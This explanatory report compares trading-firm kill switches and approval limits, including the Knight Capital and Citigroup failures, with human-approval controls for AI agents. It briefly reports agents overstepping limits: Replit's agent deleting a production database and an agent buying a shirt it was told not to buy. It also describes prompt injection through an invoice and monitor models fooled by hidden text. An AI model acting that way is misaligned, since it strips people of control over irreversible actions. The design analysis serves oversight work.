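*Kill functionality* (2017), from the regulator ESMA, explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures as its kill switch instead of a single button. The firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately and with a single decision. A firm that needs five managers to agree, or that has to phone each exchange and persuade it to cancel the orders, would probably fail this test.

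Article 12 requires the firm to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, as well as the trader, desk or client, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling them all. If one of a firm's twelve algorithms malfunctions, for example, the firm can cancel that algorithm's orders and leave the other eleven running. A firm that couldn't trace its orders would have to cancel everything or work out which orders were faulty while the algorithm kept trading.

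The kill functionality can't reverse executed trades. For example, a faulty program might order 100,000 shares at €20 and buy 60,000 before the firm intervenes. The firm can cancel the order for the remaining 40,000, but it still owns €1.2 million of shares that it didn't want. If it sells them at an average of €19, it loses €60,000. If it waits for a better price, it risks a larger loss.

ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside company's algorithms to be able to suspend them without that company's consent or intervention. The purchasing firm should have the same power over an agent it rents from a supplier. It could revoke the agent's login to the payment system, cancel scheduled bank payments and clear any waiting requests. If three agents share one login, though, the firm can't shut out one without stopping the other two. It would also need to label every action with the agent, the task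 and the employee who requested it.

### Kill switches at the exchange

A firm's own kill switch may fail along with the rest of its systems. RTS 7 therefore requires EU trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in the following circumstances:

- the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself
- the order book contains erroneous duplicated orders
- the market operator or the regulator has suspended the member

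The venue can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator, or the firm or clearing house that settles the member's trades.

Venues must also be able to cancel completed trades, but the ground RTS 7 gives is a malfunction of the venue's own trading system or volatility controls, not a member's mistake. Venues must publish a cancellation policy that includes measures to minimise erroneous trades and a way of resolving disputes, so a firm may still have some recourse, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

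In the United States, some exchanges offer kill switches as an optional service, and the trigger varies. Nasdaq explained in 2020 that its switch automatically disables a firm's order entry and cancels its open orders when the firm's total for the day exceeds a limit the firm has set. The total counts executed trades and can also include open orders. Nasdaq sends emails as the total passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. Someone at the firm can also trigger the switch by setting the limit below the current total. The firm has to call Nasdaq's trade desk to start again.

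Nasdaq called its kill switch a "post trade, best efforts process", so it might not stop a firm's trading at exactly the limit. It also counted trading on each of Nasdaq's three stock markets separately, so a firm with a $10 million limit on each could trade about $30 million before all three cut it off. The switch did not count or cancel orders routed to other exchanges.

NYSE's kill switch, which works only on a firm's instruction, can block new orders, cancel open ones, or both. Some orders for the opening or closing auction stay in place because exchange rules forbid cancelling them after a cutoff time. A blocked firm can still cancel orders, so it can reduce its exposure but not add to it.

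Restarting trading is deliberately harder than stopping it. If a clearing firm, which is responsible for settling a trading firm's trades, uses the kill switch to block that firm, only the clearing firm can lift the block. If the exchange automatically blocks a firm for exceeding its daily limit, the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* require the trading firm's consent before it can resume, and also its clearing firm's consent if the trading firm has arranged for that. On NYSE's options markets, a firm that breaches its limits in many underlying securities at nearly the same time has to email the exchange, whose staff approve the restart manually.

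For the purchasing agent, the bank could act as the exchange does, by freezing the account the agent pays from. This would work even if the firm's own software had failed, but the agent could still send emails and delete records. The firm needs a list of every system the agent can reach, and a way to cut off its access to each one from outside.

### Block, pause, override and shutdown compared

| Intervention | Trigger | Who acts | What happens meanwhile | What the firm can recover |
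|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | An order exceeds a limit | Software | Other orders continue | Everything, because the order never reached the market |
| Pause after repetition | A strategy reaches its set number of executions | Software stops it; designated staff restart it | The trading system stays off | Open orders, if the firm cancels them; earlier trades stand |
| Override | The firm wants to submit a blocked order | Risk function verifies; designated person authorises | The order stays blocked | Everything until submission, then only the part that has not traded |
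| Real-time alert | Signs of disorderly or unexpected trading | Trader and independent monitor | Trading continues until someone intervenes | Orders still open at that point |
| Firm's kill functionality | An emergency | The firm, by a single decision | Orders can trade until the cancellation takes effect | Unexecuted orders |
| Exchange kill switch | A request, a suspension, duplicated orders or a breached limit, depending on the exchange | Exchange staff or software, or the firm through the exchange's software | Orders elsewhere continue | Most unexecuted orders on that exchange |

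An approval threshold would work partly like a block, because the software stops the action, and partly like an override, because a person decides whether it goes ahead. Nothing is lost while the person decides, as long as the action makes sense on its own.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Shutting down a trading program suddenly is often unsafe. A program might buy one company's shares and immediately sell a similar company's shares, so that a fall in the whole market would cost the firm little. If the firm shuts the program down between the two trades, it is left with only the first and is exposed to the risk that the second would have offset. A sudden shutdown can also hurt other traders. If a firm that supplies many of the offers to buy and sell a share withdraws them all at once, the next large order may move the price sharply.

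Article 14 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. They need trained staff, a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and another way to manage the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind. They must review and test these arrangements every year and plan for staff or systems being unavailable. In the example of the two trades, somebody has to know that the second trade is missing and be able to make it by hand.

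Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a worse mess because its steps are more varied. Suppose the purchasing agent is replacing a supplier. It cancels the old contract, orders from the new supplier and pays a deposit. If the firm stops it after the first step, the firm has no supplier. If the agent is stopped after paying a $4,800 invoice but before recording the payment, it may pay the invoice again when it restarts. An agent stopped while moving records to a new database, deleting each old one as it goes, would leave some records in each database.

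The agent should order from the new supplier before it cancels the old contract, and copy all the records before deleting any. To reduce the risk of double payment, the purchasing firm should compare the agent's log with the bank's record before restarting the agent. Article 17 of RTS 6 has a similar requirement for trading firms, which must reconcile their own trading logs with records from venues and brokers.

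It would also help to have two ways of stopping the agent. An orderly stop, which lets the agent finish its current group of steps, is better when it is working correctly but has reached a limit. If the agent is deleting the wrong records, every further step adds to the damage, so the firm should stop it immediately and have a person clean up. NYSE accepts cancellations from a blocked firm, and this is a useful model because the person cleaning up needs to be able to withdraw scheduled payments while the agent stays blocked from scheduling new ones.

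Waiting for approval can leave a task half-finished, just as a shutdown can. If the firm requires sign-off only for the new supplier's deposit, the agent will already have cancelled the old contract by the time the manager sees the request, and refusing it will leave the firm without a supplier. The manager should see the whole plan before the agent cancels anything, even though the cancellation costs nothing and would pass any spending limit.

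## What happened when trading limits failed?

In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent billions of dollars of unintended orders to the market, and in 2022 a typing mistake at Citigroup did the same. The orders went out even though each firm had at least one limit far below the size of its error.

### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and did not retest Power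 Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

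On August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders, which activated Power Peg and caused it to send child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

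The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would have helped little. Knight needed a limit on the total. The unexplained trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the router, the software that sent orders. The router therefore kept sending orders after the account exceeded its limit.

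The final positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they built up at a steady rate, the account passed the $2 million limit within the first second. That limit might have been too low for an automatic stop, since the account also held other kinds of positions and the limit had never had to block anything. But at the same rate, even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a proportional share of the loss would have been about $7 million.

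Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened. However, their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so they had to know each limit from memory. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

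From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees, citing the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails went unread; Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been much safer.

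A human check could have prevented the accident, even though nobody could have approved 4 million trades by hand. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server. Copying code to a server involves no dollar amount, so no dollar threshold would have triggered a review by a second person. A firm with an AI purchasing agent should likewise require sign-off for changes to the agent's software and payment settings, whatever threshold it chooses for invoices.

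Knight had also missed a chance to find the gap. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, an approach unlikely to find missing controls. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

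### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a Citigroup trader in London set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. The sale was a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

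The trader did check the value before continuing. But the system could not get the index price from its data feed and used −1 instead, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks and large investment firms. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks together, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

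One of those soft warnings was for a basket worth more than $100 million, which was the check the trader needed. But without market data, the warning could not give the basket's total value, or "wave notional". It appeared at the bottom of the list and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

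Both regulators criticised the design of the long first list, but a shorter one might not have prevented the accident. The second pop-up was short and showed the correct total, and it did not prevent the accident either. The trader had already checked the value once and may have treated the confirmation as a formality. Habit may also have contributed. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader who had closed a warning pop-up said that traders received it often because of data and price-limit problems.

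The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader sends on the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The electronic trading system refuses some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm receives the remainder | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later controls suspend most of these | 242 | $163 billion |
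| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The two regulators give different figures because they emphasise different stages. The PRA says that orders worth $196 billion were generated in the electronic trading system for execution, while the FCA says that $189 billion went to the algorithm. The difference is the seven orders that the system refused because of missing data and holiday market closures.

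The algorithm was designed to sell gradually over the whole day, which limited the damage, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million.

### The wrong quantity and the wrong number

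Citigroup's hard block on value applied to each stock separately and was set at $2 billion. The typing mistake spread $444 billion over 349 stocks, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. The London desk had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the accident. The same block in London would have cancelled every order.

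The $4 billion limit was loose, at almost 70 times the intended sale, but it would have worked because it measured the quantity that the trader had got wrong. A second hard block would also have stopped the whole basket. It rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed the algorithm. Citigroup already had both controls but had not extended them to this desk's orders.

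The limit per stock was also too high. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, and the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times that amount. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days after the accident. On its own, the lower limit would still allow a basket of 349 orders worth up to $87 billion. Citigroup therefore added the $4 billion basket limit in London as well, and extended the check that compares orders with daily trading.

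Even the basket limit allows large mistakes. If each unit of the index had been worth $50, the same typing error would have created a $2.9 billion basket, which is below the limit and about twice what Citigroup sold in 2022. The firm would have to rely on its other controls to catch an error of that size, including soft warnings that a trader can dismiss.

Another limit had become too loose. The trading system suspended an order once the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the accident. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA believes that a 5 percent limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. If Citigroup had set a date for the limit to return to 5 percent,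 someone would have had to decide whether the higher limit was still necessary.

### Who was watching at Citigroup

The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on planned leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering desk usually watched orders from outside clients. Within six seconds its system received 284 alerts, one for each order worth more than $25 million, and the desk escalated none of them. As the market fell, it answered questions from clients, called Citigroup's own trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. The FCA also found that the monitoring team was understaffed, with one job vacant for a year.

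A separate team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Combining the alerts would have been better than discarding them, though some filtering is probably unavoidable when one mistake can produce hundreds of alerts. The PRA notes that the covering desk's system showed that all 284 alerts came from a single desk and trader. A single message that one trader had just submitted $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to miss.

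The trader discovered the mistake by chance. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that would gain if prices fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. The trader returned to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them.

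### A control that had been off for months

Citigroup's internal audit had already found in 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. In another part of the business, traders did not know they needed approval to change a maximum trade size, and they changed it about 985 times in roughly a year without approval. The PRA counts only 31 of those changes as increases, so most of them may have done little harm.

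An incident in May 2021 is more worrying for anyone who relies on automatic limits. That January, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated one in another system. A software bug also switched off the control on repeated orders. Nobody noticed for four months, until the order router sent more than a million orders in one stock in about half an hour. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitoring staff had received no alerts because the alerts came from the disabled control.

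A control that has failed can look the same as one that has had nothing to block. Sending it something it should stop shows which it is. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. Each month, the firm that runs the purchasing agent could submit a fake $50,000 invoice, payable to an account the firm owns, and confirm that the payment software holds it.

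### Five faults and their remedies

The purchasing agent's firm could make any of the same mistakes, and a lower threshold would fix only one of them:

| Fault | Where it occurred | How it could happen with the agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit not enforced | Knight | A policy sets a daily limit of $20,000, but the payment software does not check it | Connect the limit to the payment tool |
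| Wrong quantity limited | Citigroup | Each invoice has a cap, but a batch of 300 invoices does not | Cap the batch as well |
| Number too high | Citigroup | The threshold is $500,000 and the largest normal bill is $8,000 | Lower the threshold |
| Too many warnings | Citigroup | A manager can approve 200 flagged payments with one click | Show the total first, and require separate approval for the largest payments |
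| Nobody watching effectively | Both | Alerts go to a manager who is on holiday | Name a deputy, and stop the agent if nobody answers |

If a threshold fails to stop a bad payment, the firm should therefore check whether the software enforced the threshold and whether the threshold measured the right thing before lowering it. Otherwise, lowering it may only send more harmless requests to a manager who already approves them without reading them.

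### How well do trading limits usually work?

We can't judge from these two accidents how often limits work, because we hear about disasters but rarely about the errors that a limit prevented. If Citigroup's London desk had used the New York limit, the trader would have seen a rejection and retyped the order, and regulators would have had no accident to describe. Even on the day of the accident, hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the basket by value. To judge a limit, we would need to know how many errors it stopped, how many it missed and how many legitimate orders it blocked.

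The FCA's 2025 review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, which varied in size. The review is useful because it was not prompted by an accident. Many of the firms ran their checks at an internal gateway, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Knight's router lacked adequate checks on orders before they left the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the controls, as many of Citigroup's had been. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Some that used another company's algorithms poorly understood how that company had developed them. In some cases, a few staff had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

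However, the evidence behind the favourable finding is limited. The FCA worked mainly from the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings. Knight's self-assessment had also concluded that its controls complied with the rules.

Problems like Citigroup's evidently did not end in 2022. In November 2026 the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) put algorithmic trading controls first in its list of resilience topics. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator had found failures that led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring.

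A firm can collect better evidence about its own agent. If the $5,000 threshold holds 40 payments in a month and the manager finds that three are mistakes, the firm knows that the threshold also delayed 37 legitimate payments. To estimate how many mistakes the threshold missed, the firm also has to check a random sample of the payments that weren't held. Similarly, some firms in the FCA review rechecked a random sample of the market abuse alerts that their staff had already closed.

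## What do agent systems and AI rules send to a human today?

Most AI agents today ask for human approval based on the type of action they are about to take, such as running a command or changing a file outside a protected folder. Some, mainly those that buy things, also have dollar limits. Laws and official guidance call for human oversight of risky actions, but mostly let firms decide how risky an action must be to need approval.

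### What makes an agent stop

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent systems, relying on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports up to April 2026. They found that 15 of the 21 can pause and ask a person to approve an action. Many of these are coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Different products ask for different reasons:

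| Trigger | Examples in the survey | When a purchasing agent would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every action | Claude Code's default mode, Gemini CLI's restricted mode | Before each payment, edit or email |
| Leaving a restricted area | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode | When it needs a system the firm has not opened to it |
| High estimated risk | Cursor | Before a payment that the software rates as risky |
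| A dangerous pattern | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | When a request matches a known danger, such as deleting every supplier record |
| The user's own rules | Copilot CLI | When it requests a tool on the ask-first list |
| Low confidence | Microsoft Agent Framework | When it can't tell which of two suppliers sent a bill |

The first trigger is the simplest, but it produces many requests. According to Wang and colleagues, one ordinary programming task in Claude Code can lead to dozens of prompts, one for each file change and command.

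Codex reduces the number of approval prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and networks. The agent works freely there, and the software asks a person for approval only when an action would reach outside the sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent.

This works well for coding because most of the work stays on the programmer's own machine. A payment always takes effect outside the sandbox, so the purchasing agent would still have to ask for approval to pay each invoice, but it could compare prices and prepare payments without interrupting anyone.

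A sandbox also needs the right boundary. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the accident to settings that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. If the boundary is too wide, an agent can do damage inside it without ever triggering a request for sign-off.

Users can often turn off approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* counts five permission levels in Claude Code, the loosest with no approval step, and Copilot CLI has a similar setting called YOLO. In a firm, the person choosing the setting may be the one most annoyed by the prompts. The SEC refused to let brokers' customers control their own credit limits for much the same reason, and a firm should probably reserve this setting for an administrator.

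### Lists of tools and the missing dollar amount

A common way to control an agent is to sort its tools into three lists: allowed, refused and ask first. In Copilot CLI, for example, a user can allow or deny a tool by name.

Such a list can't express a $5,000 threshold, because the same tool pays $40 and $40,000. The firm would have to allow every payment or ask about every payment. To escalate only the large ones, the software has to read the amount in each request. Wang and colleagues found that only 3 of the 14 systems that let people write policies had rules that depend on the particular action or its parameters. Gemini CLI is one of them. A firm that wants a dollar threshold should therefore check that its agent can enforce one.

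Some systems accept rules in ordinary language. A user can write "ask before paying more than $5,000" in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code treats as instructions for the session. This takes no technical skill, but nothing enforces the rule if the model doesn't follow it. The model may also follow a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice to ignore the rule, an attack known as prompt injection.

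Wang and colleagues observe that more reliable rules usually require a configuration file or computer code. At the purchasing firm, the manager who knows what the threshold should be probably can't write the rule, and would have to rely on a programmer who doesn't know what a normal invoice looks like. The firm could try having a language model translate the manager's sentence into code, but in AgentSpec, a system that Wang and colleagues cite, a model generated only about 71 percent of the necessary safety rules. Someone would need to test the translated rule, for instance by submitting payments of $4,999 and $5,001.

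### What the person can answer

The simplest prompt offers two answers, allow or deny. The most common version in commercial products adds "always allow", which makes the software remember the decision. This saves time, but each use permanently widens what the agent can do alone. If the purchasing manager clicks "always allow" on a $40 payment and the software remembers only the name of the tool, the agent can pay $40,000 the next day without asking.

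Taking permission back is harder. Wang and colleagues name only Cursor's administrator policy and an agent called OpenClaw as supporting it, although users can also edit Claude Code's settings by hand. They found no product that shows users how far these permissions have grown during a session. FINRA's examiners criticised brokers for raising limits temporarily and never lowering them again, and "always allow" has the same fault by design. Attaching an expiry date or a maximum amount to the remembered answer would fix much of this problem.

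A few systems give the reviewer more useful options than approving or refusing. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it, so a manager who sees a $48,000 payment for a $4,800 bill can correct the amount instead of refusing the payment. The coding agent Devin asks the reviewer to approve its plan and later the finished code, and the reviewer can attach comments. Approving the plan first would also help with the half-finished supplier change described earlier.

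The amount of information shown varies just as much. Some prompts only request permission for the action. Others show the raw command, which a programmer can read but most managers can't. Claude Code shows proposed file edits as a comparison of old and new text. Wang and colleagues note that the rarer kinds of approval come with the most detailed displays, while the everyday prompt is often a single line of code. Reviewers can't catch an error, such as a wrong bank account, if the screen doesn't show it.

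### Sorting by reversibility and impact

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also performs medium-risk actions, but the software notifies an operator. It needs explicit approval before performing high-risk or irreversible actions.

For the purchasing agent, a catalogue search would go in the first tier, and a change to a supplier's phone number might go in the second. Deleting the supplier's record would need approval unless the firm kept a backup. The second tier keeps the operator informed without making the agent wait, but it only works if the operator reads the notice in time to undo the change.

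AWS leaves the firm to define each tier and gives no dollar amounts. Read literally, its guidance would send even a $12 payment for printer paper to the manager, because the firm may not get the money back.

The escalation rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the same flaw. It also sends an action to a person when the estimated chance of success, *p*, is below a minimum, *τ*, which raises further problems. The rule doesn't specify who estimates *p*. If the agent does, an agent that is confidently wrong will never ask. The rule also doesn't define success. A bank can process a $4,800 payment without error even though the money is going to the wrong supplier. And because the rule tests each action alone, small risks can add up. Suppose *τ* is 95 percent and the agent makes 200 record changes, each with a 96 percent chance of being right. None falls below the minimum, but about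 eight will be wrong.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks entirely (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). On sensitive sites such as email, it worked only while the user was actively watching. This constant supervision catches mistakes that a list of risky actions might miss, but it saves the user little time.

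AWS also recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the software should pass the request to a second reviewer or use a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually to keep holding it. That could still cost the firm a late fee, so the time limit should depend on when the bill is due. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue too, which would warn the firm early if its threshold is producing more requests than its managers can read.

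### Risk scores and second models

Software can estimate a risk score for each action and ask a person only when the score is high, instead of sorting actions into fixed tiers. The purchasing firm might give a high score to a new supplier, a recently changed bank account or an unusually large bill. A $3,000 payment with all three features would go to the manager, while a routine $6,000 rent payment would not.

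A research system called RTBAS scores actions in this way. In controlled experiments, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 percent. Wang and colleagues consider this the best published combination of security and convenience, and say that no commercial system has adopted it. But they also list Cursor among the products that ask a human when estimated risk is high, so companies may already use something closer to this method than they suggest.

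A more ambitious approach has a second model judge whether each action serves the user's request. If an employee asked the purchasing agent to compare laptop prices and it tried to buy twelve laptops, the second model should flag the purchase. In tests of one such system, Task Shield, only about 2 percent of attacks succeeded. But Wang and colleagues found no such check in the 21 systems. The nearest example was CrewAI, a toolkit that can have a second model audit an agent's output.

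Wang and colleagues argue that a second model can't replace human approval. An attacker who can fool the agent with hidden text may also fool the second model with the same text. The second model may also lack information that only the user has, such as whether the firm wanted to buy the laptops this month. They treat the absence from the market of systems that replace human approval with a second model as evidence for their view, because 21 teams reached the same decision independently.

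The argument about missing information seems right, and better models won't solve that problem. The evidence from the market is weaker, because cost, delay and the newness of the research could also explain why companies had not adopted these checks by April 2026. AutoPermissions, another system that Wang and colleagues cite, predicted users' approval decisions with 85 percent accuracy. That is too low for approving payments unsupervised, but it might be useful for deciding which requests to show first.

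A second model is much safer if it can only add restrictions. AWS recommends an automatic first pass that filters out actions forbidden by the firm's policies before a reviewer sees them. If an attacker fools that filter, a forbidden payment still goes to the reviewer, as it would have without the filter. If the firm lets a second model approve payments, an attacker only has to fool that model to get the money.

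### Agents that spend money

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, has a spending threshold for approval of effectively zero. It lets an agent pay merchants for a user, but the user must approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*).

Wagman expects this requirement to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that asks about every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". But Wagman doesn't think a spending limit is enough. An agent given $5,000 to book a family holiday could stay within budget but buy nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It wouldn't be clear who should bear the loss, because the user authorised the spending and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered.

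Wagman proposes a mandate, a record of the user's instructions that other parties can verify. It would include the user's priorities and say when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Google's AP2 protocol already uses digitally signed mandates, but Wagman says that in practice agent permissions still focus on price, timing and product details. A refund condition would be a good addition to a price limit because it applies to the purchases that the user can't undo. Such a condition depends on the merchant supplying accurate refund terms in a form that software can read.

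A payment service may not receive the user's instructions. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop receives a valid login that permits purchases, but no record that the user forbade this one. A $30 spending cap would not have stopped the order. The article proposes turning the request into limits that the shop and payment service can check, in this case fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase.

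Advertising has gone further with dollar thresholds, perhaps because agencies already work with written budgets. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard for agents that buy advertising. Before each purchase, the buying agent must submit its full request to separate software called a governance agent, which approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. If the purchase exceeds the buying agent's authority, the request waits for a person. The seller must also run its own check, so the buying agent can't simply skip the step.

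The protocol's documentation gives an example of a $50,000 campaign in which the agent may spend up to $20,000 per transaction and move up to $5,000 between sellers without approval. When the agent proposes a $25,000 purchase of television advertising, which is over its limit, a person reviews the request and approves it on condition that the seller reports on delivery every week. The $20,000 limit is only an example, and each advertiser sets its own. Other firms could copy the use of two limits, because moving money the advertiser has already committed carries a different risk from making a new purchase.

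Other advertising systems use different rules. The IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, publishes a buying agent that holds every booking for approval unless the user turns on automatic approval. It also caps any single proposal to move money at 30 percent of the total budget. That would be $15,000 for a $50,000 campaign and $1.5 million for a $5 million one, so the cap scales with the customer's budget but can still permit a very large mistake. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising spending, doesn't let language models carry out any spending. Conventional software does that, following the advertiser's rules.

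AdCP also lets a firm run its limits in an audit mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it. The purchasing firm could do the same for a month to see how many invoices a $5,000 threshold would send to the manager before enforcing it.

### Agents with brokerage accounts

Retail brokers have begun letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that the online broker Robinhood did so less than a month before a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC about the practice. In their letter of 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues acknowledged that agents might help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but said agentic trading raised serious questions about investor protection and market integrity.

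Democratic lawmakers asked the SEC what oversight and guidance it had in place for agentic AI trading, and whether it had assessed the risks. They also asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster. Another question was whether existing securities laws were sufficient. The answer could lead to action by Congress, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

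The Market Access Rule covers only a small part of this. Its financial checks mainly protect the broker from customers who can't pay. If an agent puts all of a customer's $20,000 in cash into one risky share, a credit check would not stop the trade, because the customer can pay for it. Protecting the customer would need another limit, such as requiring approval for any trade worth more than 10 percent of the account.

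FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended task and that one invented fact can lead to further errors. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no agent access to systems for trading, payments or account changes.

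A firm that took the last suggestion literally wouldn't need a payment threshold, because its agent couldn't pay anyone. The advice is somewhat at odds with an earlier FINRA post that listed "trade execution agents" among the types its members were beginning to explore. Perhaps FINRA regards the ban as a sensible starting point for firms new to agents. It is probably good advice for them, but it doesn't help a broker whose customers have already connected an agent to their accounts.

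### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. An ordinary purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably does.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. A firm could let its recruitment agent reject applicants automatically and still argue that it complied, if trained staff could understand, stop and reverse the decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late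 as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so a firm should check which date now applies to its system.

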